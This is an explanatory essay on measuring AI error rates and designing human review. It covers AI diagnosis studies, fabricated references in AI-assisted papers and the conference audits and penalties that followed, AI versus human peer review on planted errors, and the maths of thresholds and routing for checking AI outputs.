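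Chen and colleagues rated what could have happened if someone had followed the advice, but no patient was exposed to it. Doctors also omit urgent treatments, and unless their decisions are rated by the same method, the 55.2% figure isn't enough to tell whether the AI is more dangerous than the doctors it would advise. The scoring is also least reliable on harm, where the language model and the clinicians disagreed most.

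### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients. Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts. It starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as it learns more. The researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases.

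MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that generalist physicians working alone were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The human baseline also depends on how much help the physicians are allowed. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes the 2025 version of the study, in which 21 doctors scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In the new study, access to references raised physicians' scores from 22% to 36%. A generalist in a hospital could also call a specialist about one of these cases, but the study didn't test teams that included specialists.

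Simulated accuracy can't set a clinical standard by itself, partly because the acceptable error rate depends on how the system is used. If a doctor who is stuck asks for a suggestion, a system that is right 83% of the time could be extremely valuable, provided the doctor can recognise a wrong suggestion and isn't misled by it. In an emergency department that used the system to decide who could go home, a 20% error rate would be intolerable if many of the errors were missed heart attacks. The same rate might be acceptable if the errors were confusions between two viruses with the same treatment, but an accuracy score counts both kinds of error equally.

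The mix of patients is also different. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so a system that tends to suggest rare diseases will do well on them. These diseases are far less common among ordinary patients, so most of those suggestions could be false alarms that lead to unnecessary tests. The researchers did estimate the price of the simulated tests, but a simulated biopsy can't cause bleeding or infection.

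Studies with real patients' records address part of this objection. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model cases, including those of real emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained their heart inflammation. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study couldn't show what would happen if doctors acted on the model's advice.

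Regulators have not yet decided what performance to require from such systems. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). An assistant that suggests diagnoses to a doctor would then need less evidence than one that orders treatment itself, even if both used the same model. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

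Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, but hasn't given a start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. This would replace simulated patients with real ones, who may forget things or describe their symptoms badly. To find out whether the system helps patients recover sooner or suffer fewer complications, the researchers would also have to let doctors use its advice and compare the results with ordinary care.

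## Errors in scientific papers and peer review

Scientific publishing has no performance goal like the ones developers and regulators agree on for a medical test. In peer review, a journal or conference sends each paper to a few experts, publishes it if they approve, and relies on readers to find the remaining mistakes. Experts read nearly every paper before publication, but they catch a much smaller share of the mistakes.

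### Which errors publishing tolerates

Journals tolerate honest mistakes because people can correct them later. If an author miscalculates an average, another researcher can redo the calculation and the journal can print a correction. A journal that insisted on perfection would publish almost nothing, and science would lose more from the missing results than it gained in accuracy. But a mistake can do harm before it is corrected. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on overloaded human review, recalls that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major trial of hydroxychloroquine because of a paper with unverifiable data. The paper was retracted after the pause.

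A fabricated reference cites a work that doesn't exist. Language models asked for sources without a search tool tend to assemble them from real names, likely titles and well-known journals. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the models fabricated between 14% and 95% of the references. A fabricated reference usually does little direct harm, but a reader who looks for the source learns that nobody checked the reference before publication, and so has reason to doubt parts of the paper that are much harder to check.

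People disagree about how much doubt a fabricated reference should cast on a paper. After an audit found fabricated references in papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, its board said that the papers' content was not necessarily invalid. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Jessica (2026) objects in *Machine learning research is not serious research* that references are evidence, so a conference should treat a made-up one like a made-up experimental result. But Jessica also describes a friend who gave a model a correct reference list to reformat just before a deadline, and the model added a paper that didn't exist.

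A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked the final list. It is weaker evidence that the authors didn't read the literature, since they may have read every real source on the list, and weaker still that their experiments are wrong. A strict rule against fabricated references can still be reasonable, because checking a reference list takes little effort and the authors are in the best position to do it.

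### From references to papers

A low error rate per reference can produce a high rate per paper. If 0.5% of references are fabricated and the errors are independent, about 18% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one fabrication (1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18). Forty is a typical number, as *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a median of 39 references per paper in 17,842 papers on language processing. To keep the share of affected papers below 1%, no more than about one reference in 4,000 could be fabricated.

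In practice, the errors cluster in a few papers. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 fabrications among 9,012, or 0.14%. Random scattering would have put them in about 11 papers, but they were in only four, and two of those contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. Clustering leaves fewer papers affected than if the errors were independent, but the affected papers have more errors each.

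### What audits of accepted papers found

GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, and its staff checked the references that the software couldn't find. They confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

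*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found a much higher rate at the same conference. About one paper in twenty had at least two references that were probably fabricated, both at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. The gap is partly due to definitions, because *Phantom References* also counted references whose author lists were substantially wrong. It also counted likely fabrications identified by software, while GPTZero's staff confirmed each fabrication in their own count.

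Two larger audits show a sharp rise in 2025. Sakai and colleagues covered ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing, while Xu and colleagues covered eight conferences on AI and security:

| Audit | Papers | Share affected |
|---|---|---:|
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | about 5%, with two or more |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language conferences, 2024 | 0.3% |
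| Sakai and colleagues | The same conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2024 | 0.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | The same conferences, 2025 | 1.6% |

The share was 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the language conferences in 2025. Sakai and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt and examined only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

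Some of the errors Xu and colleagues counted came from ordinary carelessness. Nearly a fifth of the invalid references they confirmed cited real papers under badly wrong titles. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper, "AugMix", probably copied from the "cite" button on a website many conferences use. Errors like this were common before language models, so the rise in 2025 is better evidence of AI's influence than the total is, although Xu and colleagues note that the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

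The increase in fabricated references continued in 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 in the 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, up from three the year before. In biomedical research, an audit published in *The Lancet* and described by the librarian Tay found at least one fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

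### Errors in the audits

An audit can also be wrong, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. In the first version of his study, İlter reported that 17% of references in the same 50 survey papers could not be traced. His software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters broke many genuine identifiers. He later matched 731 of these 939 references to entries in the authors' original files, and none of the 731 was fabricated.

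The faulty software also missed the real fabrications. It extracted no references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. Using it to decide which papers to reject would have punished the wrong authors.

Even the corrected software wasn't enough by itself. Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real works, and two of those carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. One cited a real paper called "Self-Refine" but gave it invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who looked up the number would have found a real paper and might not have noticed the different authors. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries. Audits that mainly match titles or identifiers therefore probably miss many fabrications of this kind.

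### Rejections and bans

Conferences have responded with severe penalties. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, used software to check the references in submissions for 2026. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Senior reviewers then examined the flagged references, and the chairs checked them again. ICLR (2026) says at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal.

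These human checks were essential because, in Sakai and colleagues' audit, the software flagged 2,950 papers and people confirmed a fabrication in only 295. If a conference had rejected papers on a similar flag alone, nine in ten of the rejected papers would have had no confirmed fabrication. The number of suspicious references in a paper helps reviewers decide which papers to check first. People confirmed a fabrication in 5% of papers with one suspicious reference, but in 77% of those with four or more.

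In 2026, ACL ran its software check after accepting papers, and its experts confirmed that more than 100 of them cited non-existent works. ACL rejected those papers, and their authors can resubmit only through the normal process. Reviewers had already caught many other papers with fabricated references, but ACL didn't publish how many, so nobody can calculate their catch rate. Checking at submission, as ICLR did, would have spared reviewers from evaluating papers that ACL later rejected.

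NeurIPS has become stricter since its board's statement about the 2025 papers. Under its 2026 handbook, authors are responsible for all references, whatever tool they used, and fabricated references violate the code of conduct. ICLR's 2027 rules also require each paper to include a section disclosing how the authors used AI.

Tay reports that arXiv can ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-generated content. This includes fabricated references, and chatbot remarks or placeholder data left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says this was partly to relieve its moderators while it wrote an AI policy.

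Publishers can also retract published work. Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature withdrew because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references.

Reviewers face penalties too. ICML, a third large machine learning conference, let some reviewers use language models and prohibited others from doing so. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers who were also authors broke the rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

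A rule that rejects a paper for one bad reference is stricter than it sounds, because an author who gets only one reference in 1,000 wrong would still have an error in about 4% of papers with 40 references. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors may copy faulty entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Their objection is convincing when a real paper is cited with the wrong title or year, which the author should be allowed to correct. It is weaker when the cited work doesn't exist, because the author could have found that out by searching for it.

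### Planted errors and human reviewers

Reviewers rarely look for fabricated references. Of the 30 reviewers in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% didn't check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but the finding is plausible, since checking 40 references takes time that reviewers would rather spend on the methods and results.

They also miss most errors in the methods and results. To measure this, a journal can plant known errors in a paper and send it to its reviewers. Three studies of medical journals did so:

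| Study | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 (34%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 607 | 9 in each of 3 papers | 2.6 to 3.0 (29–33%) |

Fiona Godlee and colleagues added weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had already accepted. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither measure affected how many of the weaknesses reviewers found. William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial for the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The report contained 13 minor errors and conclusions that its results didn't support. About two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the conclusions were unsupported.

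In Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, while those who recommended acceptance had found 17%. An editor who receives a favourable review may therefore be relying on someone who missed most of them.

Sara Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers catch errors. They randomly assigned BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and sent them three papers over several months. Training had only a small effect. The error reviewers caught most often was biased assignment of patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject a paper noticed it.

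In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested whether reviewers agree by having two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These results show that acceptance depends heavily on who reviews a paper, but they don't give an error rate, because reviewers can legitimately disagree about whether a paper is interesting.

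### AI reviewers and planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, gave AI systems a similar test. He planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, by changing some statements and deleting others, and asked general-purpose models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, to review them. Another language model judged whether each comment matched a planted error. The table shows some of the results:

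| System | Errors found, of 100 | Comments per paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 70 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 13 |

Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the 11 on Litvak's leaderboard would have found practically all of them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

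The best system's 71% catch rate is about twice that of the human reviewers in the older studies, but the papers and errors were different, and nobody gave Litvak's papers to human reviewers. Litvak also made his errors harder after the models easily found his first set, so the 71% partly reflects how hard he made the test. He ran the models between March and June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

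The larger gap in the evidence is that Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 found about seven planted errors per paper but made 51 comments. The other 44 or so may have been wrong or may have identified real faults in the original papers. An editor who spent two minutes on each comment would need more than an hour and a half per paper to check them all. A system that makes half as many comments could be more useful even if it finds fewer errors.

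### Scientists rate the reviewers

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI systems that read the same early drafts. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

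GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues no human reviewer mentioned.

The comparison favours the AI systems in one respect, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. A human reviewer limited to five might also have dropped the trivial ones. The study also can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody had a complete list of the papers' errors.

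Criticisms from two AI reviewers also overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so replacing three human reviewers with three AI systems would probably narrow the range of problems raised. Most of the AI systems' incorrect criticisms came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers and their supplements, or exaggerating minor faults. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them.

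### AI screening and human judgement

Software screening followed by human judgement works well for finding fabricated references. Xu and colleagues' software reduced 2.2 million references to 2,530 suspicious ones, and people confirmed that 739 of those were invalid. The human review took 16 people about a month. Software screening cost about four cents per paper in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans. At that price, scanning all 19,525 of ICLR's 2026 submissions would cost less than $800.

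To find what the software missed, someone would have to check a sample of the papers it passed. Confirming that a reference exists also doesn't show that it supports the sentence that cites it. Tay tested 100 references from two AI search tools that retrieve real papers and found no fabrications, but notes that such tools can still misdescribe a paper. As more authors use these tools or run a checker before submitting, fabricated references should become rarer. A clean reference list will then be weaker evidence that the authors read their sources.

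Checking whether a paper's argument is sound takes far more human time. Naito argues that if the work of reviewing grows by a fixed percentage each year, adding reviewers only delays the point at which the work exceeds their capacity. With 30% annual growth and no other increase in capacity, doubling the number of reviewers would delay that point by 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and better AI reviewers could slow the growth in human work, but the model explains why limiting submissions is attractive. ICLR's submission policies for 2027 limit each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major AI conference. Naito reports that arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month in 2026.

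### Explaining one's own paper

A conference could test whether authors understand the papers they submit by requiring a video in which an author explains the work. Limits on the number of papers don't test this.

The video would move some work from reviewers to authors. Someone who had spent a year on a proof could explain it with little preparation, while someone who had generated five proofs in a week would have to learn all five. Publishing the authors' names with each submission would also put their reputations at risk if a paper turned out to be nonsense.

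A video would still test the author, not the proof. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, or sincerely believe a flawed argument. Reviewers would still have to check the mathematics unless the authors supplied a proof that a computer could verify. Even then, someone would have to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one the paper claims to prove.

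## Choosing what people check, and counting what gets through

In the planted-error studies, peer reviewers found about a third of the major errors. Whether review is worthwhile at a catch rate like that depends on how many errors there are, how many outputs people check, and how often a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one.

### The residual error formula

Let e be the system's error rate, c the coverage, d the catch rate, and f the rate of harmful corrections, meaning the share of right outputs put before reviewers that they make wrong. Reviewers correct a wrong output only if they check it and catch the error, so a share 1 − cd of the wrong outputs gets through. They also spoil a share cf of the right ones. The residual error rate is therefore:

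e(1 − cd) + (1 − e)cf

Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 outputs of a system, catch 60% of the errors and spoil 0.5% of the right outputs. The table compares a system that is wrong 2% of the time with one that is wrong 0.2% of the time:

| | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors before review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 8 |
| Errors introduced | 49 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 129 | 58 |

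Review removes about a third of the first system's errors but nearly triples the second system's. The reviewers are equally good in both cases, but the second system makes far fewer errors for them to catch, while the number of correct outputs they could wrongly change is almost the same.

Review removes a share ecd of errors and adds (1 − e)cf, so it breaks even when ed = (1 − e)f, or:

e = f/(d + f)

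With these rates, the break-even point is 0.005/0.605, or about 0.8%. It doesn't depend on coverage, so checking only half of the second system's outputs would halve the damage, but review would still add more errors than it removed. Making fewer harmful corrections would help much more. If reviewers spoiled only 0.1% of right outputs, the break-even point would fall to about 0.17%, and review would slightly reduce errors even in the second system.

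These counts treat all errors as equally bad. If the system's errors are ten times as harmful as the ones reviewers introduce, perhaps because the system invents drug allergies and reviewers mistype dates, the break-even point is f/(10d + f), or about 0.08%. Reviewing the second system is then worthwhile because it reduces the harm from the equivalent of 200 minor errors to the equivalent of 130 (8 serious errors and 50 minor ones). If instead the reviewers' errors are three times as harmful as the system's, reviewing even the first system does more harm than good.

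Review also costs money. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for when to pay for it. A person should check an output if its chance of being wrong is greater than the chance that it would still be wrong after review, plus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If review costs $2, an error costs $500, and an output has a 1% chance of being wrong after review, the threshold is 1.4%. If an error cost $50,000, the threshold would still be just over 1%, because there is no point in paying someone to check an output that is already as reliable as it would be after review.

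Both d and f depend on what happens after a reviewer notices something. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, an agent or a tool flagged a problem but the error remained, so counting flags would overstate the catch rate. This doesn't show that warnings are useless, because a sample of failures excludes any runs that warnings rescued.

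Counting false alarms can overstate harmful corrections in the same way. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models reviewed answers and sent some back for revision. A model reviewing its own answers rejected 18 of the right ones (35%). Revision changed only three of those 18, and all three became wrong. Harmful corrections therefore affected about 6% of the right answers, and would have affected many more if the model had changed every answer it rejected.

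### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer can catch some of the errors that the first misses. Suppose the first reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a second with the same rates then checks all 10,000 outputs of the system with a 2% error rate. If their misses are independent, the second catches 60% of the 80 errors that the first missed, leaving 32.

But some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and two reviewers each catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. Together they miss 1 obvious error and 49 subtle ones, or 50 of the 200.

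The second reviewer also introduces about 49 errors, while undoing some of those the first introduced. In total, the second review reduces the number of errors from 129 to about 101 if the misses are independent, and to only about 119 if they aren't. That is a small improvement for another 10,000 checks. Rechecking only the first reviewer's 169 changes would take far fewer checks. Of those changes, 49 are harmful, and a second person with the same rates would undo about 29 of them and spoil perhaps one good correction, leaving about 100 errors.

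AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several AI systems that grade texts, such as essays and chatbot replies, against lists of criteria. Two of them, including one called Jev, return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, while the others are language models that can reason before answering. The language models repeated 96% of the verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points above the best single system, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

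Some of these shared errors may be differences in scoring convention, since human graders set the reference labels and most of the AI judges gave lower marks than they did. But other research also finds that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are substantially more correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A stronger model may therefore be a better reviewer in general but still miss the errors that another strong model makes, and only testing it on those errors can show whether it does.

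### Scores and thresholds

Few organisations can check every output twice, and many can't check them all even once. To decide what to check, they can give each output a score that should be lower when the output is more likely to be wrong. This could be a confidence rating that the model generates, the probability it assigned to its answer, the agreement between repeated answers, or a prediction from another model trained on past errors. They then send outputs that score below a threshold to a person and accept the rest. The MASAI trial similarly used a risk score so that a second radiologist read only the most suspicious mammograms.

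A good score can save a great deal of work. The table returns to the system that is wrong 2% of the time, with reviewers who catch 60% of errors and spoil 0.5% of right outputs:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Caught | Introduced | Errors left in all 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,000 at random | 20 | 12 | 5 | 193 |
| 1,000 with the lowest scores | 120 | 72 | 4 | 132 |
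| All 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 49 | 129 |

If the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs contains 60% of the errors, checking that tenth does almost as much good as checking everything. Routing can even make review worthwhile for the better system. If 12 of its 20 errors are among the 1,000 reviewed outputs, the error rate in that group is 1.2%, which is above the break-even point. Review then reduces the total to about 18 errors. These figures assume that reviewers do as well on the routed cases as on the rest. They could do worse, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people.

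The other 80 errors of the 2% system are in the 9,000 outputs that nobody checks. A perfect reviewer would still leave them there.

Moving the threshold traces a curve of error against coverage. With no review, 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong. With a tenth reviewed, 80 out of 9,000 are wrong, or 0.9%. If the score is informative, the error rate among accepted outputs falls steeply at first, and if the score is worthless, it doesn't fall at all. (Papers on this subject often use "coverage" for the share accepted without review, so their curves run in the opposite direction.)

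Researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove in *Auditing the Judge* that this measure gives equal weight to every possible amount of review, so it can mislead an organisation that can check only one output in twenty.

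Researchers compared two scores for answers to maths problems from three small language models. One was the probability that the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the other came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For one combination of model and test, the AUROCs were too close to tell apart, but the probe put 9.3 percentage points more of the errors in the lowest-scoring 5% of answers. Across all six combinations, this advantage ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. The probe did worse when they trained it on one set of problems and used it on another, so a hospital or bank would have to validate such a score on its own cases.

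### Confident errors

Confidence-based routing fails when a system is as confident about its wrong answers as about its right ones. This was a main reason it improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points in Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026).

How an organisation calculates the score can matter as much as the model. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight versions of the prompt and output format, which agreed with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions. All eight used the same rule, which flagged outputs scoring below 0.99 for human review, but the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

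With the standard prompt, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. The flagged outputs contained roughly two-thirds of the errors. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged only about 11 of the 1,200 outputs and left more than 370 errors among those it accepted. An organisation that changed its prompt this way would have had almost no outputs to review, even though the model's error rate stayed the same.

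The step-by-step result may reflect a scoring fault rather than real overconfidence, because Yorke's software took the probability at one point in the output, which could come before the final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about how reasoning affects a model's confidence, but it strongly supports the case that an organisation should check how many errors its rule flags.

Agreement between versions was not a safe substitute. All eight versions agreed on 908 questions, but their shared answer differed from the human coders' on 191 of them. If people had checked only the questions on which the versions disagreed, they would have missed more than half of the standard version's errors. The human coders may have been wrong about some of the 191, since a question can fit more than one topic. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) observes, two models'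 agreement isn't enough to tell a right answer from a shared mistake.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

How much human work an AI system needs can depend on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and state its confidence.

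OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues set a target of 76% for the agent and its reviewers together. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent and the other half to test it. To meet the target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would therefore create about a third more work for reviewers, even though it was slightly more accurate on its own.

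The reason is that Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better than GPT-5.4's did, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60. Among the cases that weren't sent to reviewers, about 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, without having anyone review them. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise the total above 90%. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 would still meet the target with its threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not.

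The percentages also depend on which confidence levels each agent uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, which left few possible thresholds, and it met the target only when a person reviewed every case. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. Qwen still needed nearly twice as much review, because the nearest available threshold made it much more reliable than the target required. It is therefore safer to compare systems across a range of targets than to rely on a single target.

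### Sending people the errors they can fix

A threshold sends people the outputs most likely to be wrong, but review may improve other outputs more. Suppose one kind of output is wrong 30% of the time and reviewers catch 10% of its errors, while another is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. A simple threshold would send reviewers the first kind, even though checking 100 of those outputs corrects three errors and checking 100 of the second kind corrects eight.

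Learned deferral tries to avoid this by training the routing rule on the past performance of both the system and its reviewers. The rule then sends a case to a person when the person is likely to do better than the system, rather than whenever the system is likely to be wrong. The drawback is that someone has to record reviewers' decisions on many cases with known answers, including cases that would normally bypass them, and do this again when the staff or the system changes.

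Whatever rule it uses to choose what people check, an organisation may want a statistical guarantee that no more than, say, 1% of the outputs it accepts without review are wrong. It can take a sample of outputs with known answers and calculate, for each possible review threshold, the highest error rate that the sample doesn't rule out. It then picks the threshold that needs the least review while keeping this rate below 1%, and tests that threshold once on new cases.

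The second test is necessary because the threshold that looks best may do so only by luck. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that only just met their target on the first half of the cases, 46% of those thresholds passed on the second half. When they required thresholds to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half, 95% passed.

Lonkar adds two conditions for financial documents. The system must not send people more outputs than they can handle, and each type of critical detail, such as amounts or minus signs, must meet its own limit so that a good average can't hide errors in it. If no threshold satisfies every condition, the system isn't fit for automatic use, and the organisation must not relax the limit after seeing the test results.

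Even a sound guarantee applies only to cases like those in the sample, so people still need to audit a random selection of accepted outputs. In the example above, an audit of 300 of the 9,000 accepted outputs should find about three errors. If it finds ten, the score probably no longer screens out errors as well as it did on the sample.

### Errors in food benefits

The US food-benefit programme, SNAP, already relies on random audits. Each month, every state re-examines a sample of households' cases in detail, partly by interviewing people again. The results are used to calculate a payment error rate, the money overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. For some states, that part could exceed a billion dollars a year.

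A state can reduce its payment error rate by having experienced staff check cases before it pays, but they can't check every detail of every case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used the audit records to simulate three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest cases. In the second, a language model reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the third, which combines the two, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search the riskiest unflagged cases.

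Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, DC) that started at 6% or more, the combined method brought 26 below the limit, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of that difference comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, that 80% of flags are real, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. Staff would therefore correct nearly eight errors in an hour of checking flags. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong there. Even if every part searched contained one error, staff would correct only three in an hour. Under these assumptions, checking flags always corrects more errors per hour than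 searching, as long as there are flags left to check.

Flags run out sooner in some states than in others, because the language model can't find income that an applicant never reported. Flags alone quickly bring the error rate below 6% in California, but Massachusetts also needs the slower search.

The combined method remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. But no state has tested the AI tool he describes. A fifth of its flags are false, and the simulation leaves out cases where a false flag leads staff to change a correct payment. A trial would need to count how often this happens.

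### When there are more outputs than reviewers can handle

Review works only if staff have time for it. According to Naito, the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one can't exceed the reviewers' total time. Otherwise, some outputs go unchecked or reviewers rush.

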